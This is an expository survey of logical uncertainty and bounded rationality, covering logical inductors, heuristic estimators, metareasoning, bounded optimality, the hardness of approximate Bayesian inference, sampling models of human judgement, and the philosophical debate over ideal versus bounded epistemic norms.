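An agent is a logical inductor if its prices meet the logical induction criterion, which is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. Standard betting arguments require an agent to be safe from every opponent, including one who knows a theorem that the agent doesn't. The logical induction criterion rules out only unlimited profits by traders with limited computing time, so a trader may still make a finite profit.

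### Setting prices against one trader

The algorithm sets prices after it receives the traders' strategies for the day. For example, a single trader that values a sentence A at 70 cents orders 2 × (0.7 − p) shares at price p, where a negative order is a sale.

| Price of A | Order | Profit if A is true | Profit if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | Buys 1 share | $0.80 | −$0.20 |
| $0.70 | None | $0 | $0 |
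| $0.90 | Sells 0.4 shares | −$0.04 | $0.36 |

The trader makes no trade at $0.70, so it can't make a profit. The algorithm finds such a price by adding the trader's order to the price and cutting the result off at $0 and $1. This moves a price of $0.20 to $1 and a price of $0.90 to $0.50, but leaves $0.70 unchanged. A trader that always buys two shares pushes the price to $1. It can then buy any number of shares without making a profit, because a share is never worth more than $1.

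A trader may deal in many sentences at once, but its orders must change continuously with the prices. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the rule for adjusting prices leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. Without continuity, there might be no such list. Consider the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". A trader that buys below 50 cents and sells at 50 cents or above would profit at any price. A continuous trader that switches from buying to selling as the price rises must neither buy nor sell at some price in between.

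The exact prices may be irrational numbers, so the algorithm searches for fractions that are close enough. On day n it accepts a list of prices if the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars under any assignment of truth values. The trader then gains less than $1 in total, so it never exploits the market.

### Many traders and their weights

The algorithm combines all traders into one. It lists every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit, and stops any program that exceeds its limit. Every polynomial-time trader appears on this list, and the kth trader joins the combined trader on day k.

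The algorithm makes many copies of each trader, with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It scales down a copy's orders whenever they could lose more than the copy has left, and stops the copy from trading if the trader's original strategy could already have lost the whole budget. It then adds up all the orders, weighting those from trader k's copy with a budget of b dollars by 2^(−k−b).

With these weights, all the copies together can never lose more than $2. If any trader exploited the market, one of its copies would gain without limit. That copy's weight is small but fixed, so the combined trader would also gain without limit. But the algorithm sets prices so that the combined trader gains less than $1 in total, so no trader on the list can exploit the market.

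The weights act as a prior. Suppose two traders disagree about a sentence. One orders 0.9 − p shares and the other 0.2 − p. Nobody else trades it, neither trader is short of money, and the algorithm finds the exact price at which their weighted orders cancel. If the optimist is trader 1 and the pessimist is trader 2, their copies have total weights of 1/2 and 1/4, and the price is

(0.9 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/4) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 0.67.

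If they swap places on the list, the price is 0.43. Nothing in mathematics determines which trader should come first.

The traders' influence then changes with experience. Suppose the optimist could have lost $3 on its bets on other sentences. Its copies with budgets of $1, $2 and $3 drop out, which leaves an eighth of its original weight. In the first ordering, the price falls from 0.67 to 0.34. Each dollar of possible loss halves a trader's weight, much as Bayes' rule halves a hypothesis's weight each time it gave probability 1/2 to what happened. An unsettled bet counts as a possible loss until a proof settles it, so a trader with good judgement about hard theorems may have little influence for a long time.

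The limiting prices also resemble Solomonoff's universal prior. If one adds symbols that do not appear in the axioms to the language, and uses them to represent a sequence of observed bits, the limiting price of any finite string is at least a fixed constant times its universal probability. The limiting prices also give positive probability to the axioms of arithmetic all being true together, which universal priors do not when a string of bits represents a list of all sentences. Like Solomonoff's predictions, the limiting prices are only limit computable.

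### What a logical inductor learns

If the axioms are consistent, the price of every sentence converges. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low, sell high and make 20 cents each time. The limiting prices are coherent, and they are $1 for theorems and $0 for disprovable sentences.

If a sentence can be neither proved nor disproved, its limiting probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the price of such a sentence fell towards zero. A trader could buy one share for 50 cents, another for 25, another for 12.5, and so on. It would never spend more than $1, but there would always be a plausible assignment of truth values in which each share was worth $1.

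A logical inductor also learns patterns long before it sees the proofs. Consider a very slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although nobody can prove this for all inputs at once. For each n, the sentence "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" can be proved by running the program. On day 50, the proof for input 50 might still be 2⁵⁰ days away. Even so, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1. Otherwise, a trader could buy one of these sentences whenever its price was below, say, 95 cents, wait for the proof, gain at least 5 cents, and repeat forever.

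A polynomial-time program must be able to write out the sentences, but their proofs can have any length. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them.

The inductor's prices for "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" will come to add up to about $1 on day n, even if it has not determined which output will appear, because traders could otherwise profit by buying or selling all three together. Gaifman's approach requires someone to choose which sentences must have consistent probabilities, whereas here traders enforce any such relation that a fast program can list, although only after they have had time to learn it.

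Some sequences have no pattern that a trader can use. One example is the digits of pi at positions that grow so fast that nobody can compute the nth one by day n. Suppose 10% of these digits are 7s, and no polynomial-time selection rule, even one that uses the market's prices, finds a subsequence with a different frequency. Then the price on day n of "the nth of these digits is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows. Under the same assumption about the first digits in the Benford test, the price approaches 30.1 cents, although nobody has written that number into the algorithm.

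Correct probabilities can look badly calibrated. Suppose one unpredictable digit settles the first sentence, a second settles the next ten, a third settles the next hundred, and so on, so that the sentences in each block are either all true or all false. The right probability for each sentence is 50%. But after a block of a million, either at least 90% of the sentences so far are true or at most 10% are, and both are far from 50%.

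The calibration theorem is therefore conditional. If the proportion of truths among the sentences priced near 80 cents settles, it settles near 80%. Otherwise, it still returns to about 80% repeatedly. If a polynomial-time program can find out how each forecast turned out before the next one is due, there is a stronger guarantee that the average difference between price and truth goes to zero.

Since the sentences can describe computer programs, they can describe the market itself. A logical inductor learns its own current prices, to within an error that shrinks over time. It can also handle paradoxical sentences, such as "today's price of this sentence is below 80 cents". If there is a new version of this sentence each day, the price approaches 80 cents and ends up so close that no trader can profit by predicting which side of 80 cents it will fall on.

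The inductor's current price for a sentence also approaches the price it expects to assign later. If it expected to price a sentence at 90 cents next month, it would learn to price it at about 90 cents now. Roughly, if it supposes that it will later be more than 95% confident of a sentence, then under that supposition it is already at least about 95% confident of it. The exact theorem uses a gradual threshold instead of a sharp one at 95%, so that the inductor can still disagree with its future self about paradoxical sentences.

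### What remains open on any given day

All these guarantees are about the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. It could set every price to zero for the first trillion days, including the price of "1 + 1 = 2". The criterion therefore doesn't restrict an agent's credence in a single sentence on a single day.

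Solomonoff's theory also allows strange predictions at particular moments, but the length of the true program limits the total error. Logical induction has no comparably useful limit. The probability it assigns to the nth sentence in a learnable pattern eventually stays within any given margin of the right value, but the theorem doesn't give a date by which this happens, so a mathematician deciding how much to trust a conjecture this year can't tell whether it has happened yet.

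The prior also still affects the limiting probabilities of sentences that the axioms don't settle. Two logical inductors must eventually agree on every theorem, but they may disagree forever about an undecidable sentence, just as two coherent agents may disagree about a hypothesis on which they have no evidence.

The inductor is more cautious than many mathematicians about general claims. For any computable function f, it becomes nearly certain that no contradiction in its axioms has a proof of at most f(n) symbols. But if the axioms are strong enough to state their own consistency, its credence that they are consistent stays below 1 in the limit, because they cannot prove their own consistency. Gaifman proposed in 1964 that an agent who sees every instance of a general claim confirmed should become certain of the claim. No computable method can do this for all general claims and also be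 coherent in the limit.

The algorithm is also far too slow to use, because it finds prices by trying out lists of fractions. With only 20 sentences and prices in steps of a tenth of a cent, there are about 10⁶⁰ lists, and the algorithm may have to check each against about a million assignments of truth values. A computer that made 10¹⁸ checks a second could need 3 × 10⁴⁰ years for one day's prices. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

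The algorithm needs much more computing time than the traders it defeats. A trader with enough time to compute the remote digits of pi could exploit the market by buying shares in the correct digits at 10 cents each. Legg's predictor likewise needs far more computing time than the programs whose output it can learn.

### Later theories

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016), by Kosoy and Appel, replaces the market with a direct comparison of errors. Someone first chooses how to draw questions of each size. An estimator P is optimal if every polynomial-time rival Q satisfies

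average of (P(x) − f(x))² ≤ average of (Q(x) − f(x))² + a small error,

where f(x) is the true answer to question x and the small error vanishes as the questions get larger.

Suppose x is the product of two large random primes, and we ask whether the smaller one ends in 3. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 and 9 about equally often. If no fast method can extract any information from x about whether the smaller prime ends in 3, always answering 1/4 is optimal for a fast estimator. The average squared error is then 0.1875, compared with 0.25 for always answering 0. Justifying the 1/4 doesn't require a long history of earlier questions and answers. But the result depends on how the questions are drawn, and it doesn't establish a probability for one particular product.

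Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer apply a similar idea to choices in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. A hypothesis is an efficient program that recommends an option and predicts the reward. A rational agent must test each hypothesis infinitely often, and follow those whose recommendations yield the high rewards they predict.

For example, an agent might repeatedly choose between 40 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if some remote digit of pi is odd. One hypothesis recommends the ticket and predicts a payoff of 50 cents. If the agent cannot predict the digits, this hypothesis is correct on average, and the agent learns to value the ticket at 50 cents. A hypothesis that predicts 90 cents will fail its tests. The agent never needs a full set of prices for mathematical sentences, but its guarantees also concern the long run.

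In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu start from single estimates instead. They consider a hypothetical algorithm, called a heuristic estimator, that takes a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments about it and returns a best guess. The estimator treats two quantities as independent unless it is given an argument to the contrary.

Twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, show how such an estimate develops. Near 10²⁰, about one number in 46 is prime. If n and n + 2 were independent, both would be prime about once in 2,100 cases. But if n is odd, so is n + 2, which doubles the estimate to one in 1,060. Accounting for divisibility by 3 lowers it to one in 1,410, because n and n + 2 are less likely than two unrelated numbers to both avoid multiples of 3. Accounting for all other primes gives about one in 1,610. Each step changes the estimate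 without proving that there are infinitely many twin primes.

| Theory | What it evaluates | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | An endless sequence of daily prices | The order and weights of the traders |
| Optimal polynomial-time estimators | Average error on questions of each size | How to draw the questions |
| Bounded inductive rationality | Rewards over an endless series of decisions | Which hypotheses to test, and when |
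| Heuristic estimators | One estimate, given a list of arguments | Which arguments to supply |

A heuristic estimator would come closest to giving a credence in a single sentence on a given day. However, Christiano and his co-authors list properties that it should have and report that no known candidate has them all. A major difficulty is that people can choose which arguments to give the estimator. If someone gives only the argument that n and n + 2 are both odd or both even, the estimate of the number of twin primes is about 50% too high, even though the argument is correct.

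In a 2024 follow-up, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano and colleagues argue that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If the arguments it has already seen imply that its estimate is too high, it should lower the estimate. Similarly, a logical inductor learns to bring its current prices into line with its expected future prices. Finding an algorithm for heuristic estimators that avoids predictable errors in single estimates and still accepts the arguments mathematicians find convincing remains an open problem.

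## Bounded rationality: deciding how much to compute

Theories of logical uncertainty usually treat an agent's computing time as given. But an agent can often choose how long to think, and while it thinks, its chess clock may run down or someone else may buy the house it wants. Savage doubted that the theory of rational choice could account for such disadvantages of delay. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have tried to account for them in several ways, usually under the name of bounded rationality. Some approaches optimise a single decision, others optimise each step of thought or the agent's whole program, and the oldest doesn't require the agent to optimise at all.

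### Satisficing and type II rationality

The economist Herbert Simon pointed out that real people and firms have limited time and ability to deliberate. He suggested that they often satisfice, meaning they consider options until they find one that meets a preset standard, called the aspiration level.

Suppose a chess program evaluates moves one at a time. Each move is equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 100, there are plenty of moves to try, and each evaluation uses time worth 2 points.

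| Aspiration level | Moves evaluated, on average | Average score of the chosen move | Score minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 75 | 71 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 95 | 20 | 97.5 | 57.5 |

A program with any of these levels is satisficing. The best level is 80, because a program that already has a move worth 80 would gain 2 points on average from one more evaluation and lose 2 points for making it.

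A program that chose 80 for this reason would be rational in the second of two senses that I. J. Good, who described dynamic probability, distinguished in 1971. Type I rationality is ordinary maximising of expected utility, and type II rationality maximises it "taking into account deliberation costs". A type I chess player always makes the best move its information supports, however long this takes to find, whereas a type II player stops searching when the expected improvement in its move no longer justifies the extra time.

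Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, accept that satisficing describes many real decision makers but object that it gives little guidance on how to build one. Choosing even the best aspiration level does not change the rest of the design. The chess program still evaluates moves in whatever order they come, and a program that first discarded the hopeless ones might do better.

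### The value of a computation

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed Good's idea into a theory called rational metareasoning, which treats each computation as an action with benefits and drawbacks. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes metareasoning as a decision process inside the agent. The states are the agent's beliefs, and each computation changes those beliefs and carries a penalty, but doesn't affect the outside world. At every step the agent either computes further or stops and acts.

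Let b be the agent's current beliefs, c a possible computation and b′ the beliefs it would have afterwards. If the agent plans to act straight after c, the value of the computation is

VOC(c, b) = E[max(a) U(a | b′)] − max(a) U(a | b) − cost(c),

where U(a | b) is the expected utility of action a given beliefs b, max(a) means the value for the best action, and E is the average over the possible results of c. As *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) puts the stopping rule, the agent should stop thinking and act when no computation has positive value.

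Suppose the agent that tests a random 20-digit number by trial division can buy a $1 ticket that pays $10 if the number is prime, and each division costs a hundredth of a cent. The ticket is worth buying only if the agent's credence that the number is prime is above 10%. Its credence starts at 2.2%, so without doing any divisions it would decline the ticket and gain nothing.

Now it considers dividing by all 168 primes below 1,000. The chance that none of them divides the number is about 8%. In that case its credence would be 27%, and the ticket's expected profit would be $1.70. The divisions are therefore worth 8% of $1.70, or about 14 cents, and they cost less than 2 cents.

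If the number passes, the agent could continue with all the primes up to a million. It would have about a 49% chance of finding a factor and saving the $1 ticket price, so these divisions are worth about 49 cents. But they cost up to $7.83, and the agent would pay the full amount about half the time. If these are its only options, it should buy the ticket at a credence of 27%.

The formula can mislead because it accounts for only the next computation. If the agent considers one division at a time, it never starts. Dividing by 2 can raise its credence to at most 4.3%, which is too low to justify buying the ticket, so the division has a cost and no benefit. The agent's credence passes 10% only after five divisions show that the number isn't divisible by 2, 3, 5, 7 or 11.

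Russell and Wefald's full definition avoids this mistake by assuming that the agent will also choose its later computations optimally. However, *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that finding the best sequence of computations is intractable. Practical systems therefore tend to use the one-step, or myopic, value. In approximate planning, these systems have still outperformed systems without metareasoning.

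### The regress and bounded optimality

Choosing what to compute also takes computing time. Suppose a chess program has time for five of 30 possible analyses, and the order matters because early results affect the later ones. There are about 17 million ways to choose five in order, so comparing them all would take much longer than carrying out all 30 analyses. The program could first work out how much time to spend on the comparison, but that calculation takes time as well, and so does deciding how long to spend on it, which creates a regress that threatens type II rationality.

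Russell and Subramanian avoid it by evaluating whole programs instead of single decisions. Let M be a machine, l a program that M can run, and p(E) the probability that the designer gives to environment E. The value of the program is

V(l, M) = the sum of p(E) × V(l, M, E) over all environments E,

where V(l, M, E) is the utility of everything that happens when M runs l in E. An agent is bounded optimal if its program has the highest V(l, M) of all the programs that M can run.

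This definition doesn't need a separate penalty for thinking. If a program spends ten seconds deciding how long to think, ten seconds pass on the chess clock, and any harm from the delay shows up in its results. A program that reasons about its own reasoning does better than one that simply acts only if the extra reasoning improves its results by more than the delay worsens them.

Some program always meets this standard, because a machine with limited memory can hold only finitely many programs. By contrast, a chess program that searches every line of play to the end picks the right move, but in Russell and Subramanian's example it may take 10^50 times too long and so lose every game on time.

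Under this definition, changing either the prior or the machine can change which program is best. The definition doesn't specify which prior the designer should use, and it doesn't require the program to represent credences. If the prior gave all its weight to one environment, the best program could have the right actions written into it. This is the hard-coding problem again, which a designer avoids by considering a wide range of environments.

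Russell and Subramanian construct provably bounded-optimal programs for a simple class of agents. Their example is a machine that reads the addresses on letters and must sort each letter before the next one arrives. It has several rules for reading an address, and the slower rules are more accurate. Suppose three rules take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce results worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7.

If the next letter always arrives after 8 seconds, the machine should run only the 7-second rule, which has a value of 0.7. If the letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, that rule has only a 30% chance of finishing before it arrives, and its value falls to 0.21. Running the 2-second rule and then the 5-second rule has a value of 0.25, and no other program built from these rules does better. In tests on a simulated sorter with about six letters arriving per minute, the best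 sequence of rules did about 7% better than the best single rule on the same computer.

The definition of bounded optimality does not count the computation needed to find the best program. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2 to the power of about 67 million programs. Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for richer classes of agents, so they propose a weaker standard. A program is asymptotically bounded optimal if, for some constant k, its worst-case performance on a machine k times faster is at least as good as any other program's on the original machine, in all sufficiently complex environments.

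One such program handles unknown deadlines by running the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. When time runs out, it uses the best result so far. The rounds up to 8 seconds take 15 seconds in total. On a machine four times as fast, its answer is therefore always at least as good as that of a program designed for the actual deadline. For AIXItl, the corresponding factor is about 2^l, where l is its limit on policy length in bits. Russell and Subramanian warn that an enormous factor k would make their standard unsatisfying.

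### Why approximation can be as hard as exact inference

When exact Bayesian updating takes too much computation, a designer might build an agent that approximates it, but theorems from the 1990s show that this approach has limits. The theorems concern Bayesian networks, which record which other variables each variable directly depends on and how probable its values are given the values of those variables. The chain of 30 medical variables, which needed 59 numbers instead of a billion, is a simple example.

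In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. If an algorithm could always compute the exact probabilities in polynomial time, every problem whose solutions are quick to check could also be solved in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. Huggins (2013) reviews this and the other main results in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*.

The proof turns a logic puzzle with n yes-or-no variables and a list of constraints into a network. The network represents each variable by a fair coin and has an additional variable S that is true exactly when the coins satisfy all the constraints. The probability of S is then the number of solutions divided by 2^n. This is above zero if and only if the puzzle has a solution, so anyone who can calculate this probability can tell whether the puzzle is solvable.

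Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is NP-hard too. This is easy to show when the estimate must be within a constant factor of the true probability, such as a factor of 2. The estimate is then zero exactly when the true probability is zero, so it also shows whether the puzzle has a solution.

Estimating a probability to within a fixed margin of error is also hard. According to the textbook chapter *Probabilistic Inference*, this holds for any margin below 0.5. Suppose an agent learns that S is true and can estimate the posterior probability of "yes" for the first variable to within 0.49. If the estimate is above 0.49, the true probability is above zero, so some solution has "yes" there. If it is 0.49 or lower, the true probability is below 1, so some solution has "no". The agent fixes that answer and moves on to the next variable. If the puzzle has a solution,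 the agent finds one after n estimates.

An estimate of 0.5 for a probability is never wrong by more than 0.5. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a fixed improvement on that error bound for every network. Randomized methods can't guarantee one either, unless they can solve NP-hard problems efficiently, which most complexity theorists doubt.

In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij use these results against a common defence of Bayesian models of the mind. Critics say that the brain couldn't carry out the calculations in these models, and defenders answer that it only approximates them. The paper considers the task of finding the most probable combination of hypotheses given some observations. This task is NP-hard, and so is finding a combination that is nearly as probable, or even one whose probability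 is at least some fixed value between 0 and 1.

Approximate methods often run fast in practice. Kwisthout and colleagues argue that this is because the problems they are used on happen to be tractable, so a modeller has to say which problems those are. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, notes that exact inference is tractable if each variable has few possible values and the network has low treewidth, which means roughly that it resembles a tree. The conditions that make approximation tractable are less well known. Dagum and Luby found in 1997 that a fast randomised method works if each variable's probabilities don't vary too much with the values of the variables it depends on. Huggins concludes that near-certainty makes approximation difficult. In the puzzle network, for instance, the coins completely determine S.

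These theorems concern the worst case over all networks, so a limited agent may still be able to handle the networks it actually meets. However, restricting the networks amounts to restricting the prior. An agent that considers only tree-like models can update quickly and exactly, but it gives every other model a prior of zero.

### Deciding from a few samples

Another way to save computing time is to consider a few hypotheses drawn at random, each with its posterior probability, and choose the option that most of them favour. Suppose an agent must choose between two options, and given its evidence the first has a probability of 0.7 of being right. With one sample, it picks the first option with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3, so it is right with probability

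0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

With three samples, the majority favours the first option 78.4% of the time, so the agent is right about 61% of the time. With unlimited samples, it always picks the first option and is right 70% of the time.

| Number of samples | Right if the probability is 0.7 | Right on average if all probabilities are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a random guess) | 50% | 50% |
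| 1 | 58% | 67% |
| 3 | 61% | 70% |
| 5 | 63% | 71% |
| Unlimited | 70% | 75% |

One sample would give a very poor estimate of the probability, since the estimate could only be 0 or 1. It is much more useful for choosing an option. In the right-hand column, one sample gives two-thirds of the improvement over guessing that unlimited samples would give.

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, calculated how many samples an agent should take to earn as much as possible over many decisions. Suppose acting takes one second, drawing a sample takes a fifth of a second, and a right answer earns one point while a wrong one loses a point. On the averages in the table, an agent that takes one sample earns 0.33 points per decision, or 0.28 per second. With three samples it earns 0.40 per decision but only 0.25 per second, because each decision takes longer. Vul and colleagues found that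 one sample is best under this scoring whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as drawing a sample. They consider ratios near ten reasonable for laboratory tasks, but admit this is speculation.

Relying on a few samples is risky when a rare outcome would be catastrophic. Vul and colleagues give the example of Russian roulette, played with a bullet in one of a revolver's six chambers. An agent that imagines only one possible state of the revolver will picture an empty chamber five times out of six and may pull the trigger. Vul and colleagues suggest sampling high-stakes possibilities more often than their probability warrants, which would also make extreme outcomes more prominent in the agent's thinking. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* similarly proposes that people's tendency to overweight extreme events may be a rational use of limited time.

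The calculation also assumes that the agent can draw exact samples from its posterior. In the logic puzzle, a single sample from the posterior given that S is true would be a complete solution, so drawing it is at least as hard as solving the puzzle. Vul and colleagues acknowledge that one exact sample may require a long calculation. Their results show that an agent may need very few samples, but don't show that it can draw them with little computation.

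### Evidence about human judgement

Resource-rational analysis is the study of human judgement as a good use of limited time and computation. Vul and colleagues draw on several experiments to support such an account. In one, people learned from examples to sort objects into two categories and then classified new ones. The proportion of people who chose each category closely matched the predictions of an ideal Bayesian model that averaged over all possible sorting rules. But when Goodman and colleagues examined how each of more than 100 people classified seven test items, the model predicted the individual patterns poorly. Each person seemed to have adopted one or a few rules, and more people adopted the more probable rules.

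Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked people questions such as how long a cake will bake in total if it has already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answers were close to those of a Bayesian predictor whose prior was the actual distribution of baking times. Individual answers varied about as widely as the predictor's posterior, as if each person had drawn a sample from it. This pattern held for most of the seven quantities studied, although people's predictions about human lifespans varied less than the posterior.

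If thinking takes time and effort, people should take more samples when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues tested this using data from 25 earlier studies in which participants repeatedly predicted which of two options would pay. People often choose an option that pays 70% of the time on about 70% of trials, although they would earn more by choosing it every time. An agent that takes one sample per decision does the same. Vul and colleagues estimated the number of samples from how often participants chose the better option, and measured the stakes by how much more participants could have earned by always choosing it. The logarithms of the two quantities had a correlation of 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81).

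This supports the prediction, but not conclusively. The studies differed in many other ways, and nobody observed any samples directly. Both quantities were also calculated partly from the probability that the better option would pay, which may account for some of the correlation.

Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) also explained the cake answers by sampling, but found that two samples per person were enough to explain them. They argued that such a process is too different from Bayesian inference to count as a version of it. Perhaps each person simply remembers two cakes, and the group looks Bayesian because different people remember different ones.

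Vul and colleagues reply that a person's guesses vary in ways that a fixed stock of memories wouldn't explain. A person's two guesses about the same quantity become less alike as more time passes between them. They are also less alike in people with poor working memory, even without a delay. Both findings suggest that people reuse a sample while they remember it and then draw another. But when Vul and colleagues asked people to guess the prices of products such as diamond rings several times, they couldn't tell whether the guesses were similar because people reused samples or had mistaken beliefs about prices. They don't claim that people always use few samples, since judgements of similarity seem to draw on many more and simple movements are often close to the Bayesian ideal.

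Even if the sampling account is correct, it may not show that people are rational. Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are Epistemically Rational?*, argues that the mind doesn't reason well about evidence just because it uses an algorithm that approximates Bayesian inference. He allows that treating the brain as rational within its limits may be a useful research method. The conclusion that people make the best use of their time also depends on how long a sample takes. Unless researchers measure that time independently, they can make many different patterns of choice look optimal by assuming a suitable value for it.

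### Paying for information

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun measure the resources a decision uses in bits instead of time. In *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments* (2010), Ortega writes that AIXI at first astonished him, but he found that attempts to scale it down worked only in narrow domains or on toy problems, so he decided to change the theory of rational choice itself. Ortega and Braun present the resulting theory in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011). They take their measure from thermodynamics because, they argue, every decision maker is a physical system and processing information always involves a physical process.

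The agent starts with prior probabilities p(x) of choosing each option x and moves to new probabilities q(x). It chooses q to maximise

E[U(x)] − (1/β) × D(q, p),

where E is the average under q, U(x) is the utility of option x, and

D(q, p) = the sum of q(x) × ln(q(x) / p(x)) over all options.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far q has moved from p. It is zero if the two are the same. As *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) explains, the first term rewards utility and the second charges for acquiring information. The number β determines how cheap the information is. The best q is

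q(x) = p(x) × exp(β × U(x)) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose there are two options with utilities 1 and 0. The table gives the probability of choosing the better one.

| β | Prior probability 0.5 | Prior probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

If β is zero, the penalty for using information outweighs any gain in utility, so the agent follows its prior. Suppose instead that β = 1 and the agent has an even prior over two options with utilities 1 and 0. Choosing the better option for certain yields a utility of 1 minus an information penalty of 0.69, for a net value of 0.31. Keeping the prior has a net value of 0.50, and choosing the better option with probability 0.73 has a net value of 0.62. As β grows without limit, the agent comes to maximise expected utility in the ordinary way, provided its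 prior doesn't rule out the best option.

The same formula contains Bayes' rule. Let the options be hypotheses, let p(x) be the agent's prior credence in each, and let the utility of a hypothesis be the logarithm of its likelihood, ln P(E | x). With β = 1,

q(x) = p(x) × P(E | x) / Z,

which is the posterior. For the coin that landed heads three times, a prior of 0.1 for "two-headed" rises to 0.47, as before. With β = 0.5, it rises only to 0.24, so the agent takes the evidence into account but changes its mind too little.

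A low β limits how far an agent moves from its prior, measured in bits of information, rather than how long it computes. Suppose an agent begins with an even prior over all 128-bit seeds of a pseudorandom generator and ends up certain of one. It has gained 128 bits of information, whichever generator produced the data. The agent can read the seed immediately if the generator prints it at the start of its output, but has to try about 2^127 seeds on average if the generator is secure. Similarly, a proof that takes 2^1,000 steps to find may only move an agent's credence from 0.5 to 1, a gain of one bit.

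Information and running time correspond when an agent can only draw options at random from its prior and test them. It then needs about 2^128 draws to find a particular 128-bit seed, and each additional bit doubles that number. For an agent with a faster method, Ortega and Braun's formula still gives 128 bits, even if the method takes a millisecond.

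## Whether ideal agents set a standard for limited ones

Theories of bounded rationality judge an agent by what it can do with the machine and time it has. Many philosophers instead compare it with an agent that has no limits. For example, an agent that can try only a billion of a pseudorandom generator's 2^128 seeds reports a probability of 1/2 for the next bit, while an unlimited agent would be nearly certain of that bit. Philosophers disagree about whether the limited agent should be judged by the unlimited agent's standard.

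### Carr's case for ideal norms

Carr's *Why Ideal Epistemology?* (2022) defends the study of what a believer with unlimited computing power ought to believe. Critics call such norms pointless because everyone violates them, so the norms don't distinguish a careful reasoner from a conspiracy theorist. Critics also say that "ought" implies "can", so nobody has a duty to do the impossible.

Carr replies that what someone ought to do depends on which facts we hold fixed. For example, Kerry ought to return her library books by 6:00. But given that it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true under the same library rules. Similarly, an agent ought to be certain of the bit that the seed determines, but given that it can try only a billion seeds, it ought to report 1/2. We hold none of the agent's cognitive limits fixed when we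 state ideal norms, and some of them when we state norms for limited agents.

Carr then argues that only the ideal norms are "normatively robust", meaning that they don't rest on convention and that there is a privileged answer to the question of what to hold fixed. Her argument about convention runs roughly as follows:

1. Rationality is valuable because it leads to true beliefs. People call each other rational or irrational to encourage reliable reasoning, so that they can learn from what others tell them.
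2. To trust each other's conclusions, people need to share rules of reasoning.
3. A limited person can adopt only a few of the infinitely many valid rules, and many small sets of rules would work equally well.
4. A community therefore has to settle on one set by convention.

Carr's main example, which draws on work by the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci, is an imaginary mathematician called Fictional Lagrange who goes in one step from the axioms of arithmetic to the theorem that every whole number is the sum of four squares. This inference can never lead from truth to falsehood, yet most people would call his belief a lucky guess. Carr thinks this is because our conventions don't include his rule.

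A track record could also explain the reaction. People might come to trust Lagrange if he kept being right, as Hardy came to trust Ramanujan. They distrust a single unexplained leap because most people who make such leaps are wrong.

Carr also argues that philosophers could have drawn the line elsewhere between limits that excuse an agent and limits that don't. They usually excuse slow thinking and a small memory, but not bias, delusion or overconfidence about one's own driving. The excused limits aren't the only universal ones, since overconfidence is about as common as forgetting. Nor are the unexcused limits the only ones people can work to reduce, since practice improves memory and deduction too.

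Ideal norms have a similar problem. In one of Carr's own examples of convention, one person needs to see 23 quokkas with black noses before being 80% confident that all quokkas have them, while another needs only 19. This difference has nothing to do with limited computing, since two unlimited agents with different priors could differ in the same way. In a footnote, Carr accepts that if convention settles such differences, objective Bayesianism may belong partly to the theory of limited agents. Her defence of ideal norms is strongest for logic, where an unlimited agent can adopt every valid rule and doesn't need to choose among them. But logic alone doesn't determine a prior, and AIXI is optimal only relative to the prior it starts with.

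*Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026), a reply to Carr, argues that ideal theory cannot establish robust norms by itself, and that someone must also check that its central results hold in less idealised settings.

### Thorstad's reply

Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, accepts that Dogramaci's account makes norms conventional, but denies that bounded rationality depends on that account. One could instead require limited agents to reason in whatever way makes their beliefs most accurate. This requirement isn't a convention, and it varies with individual ability, so a person who can easily think longer may have to do so.

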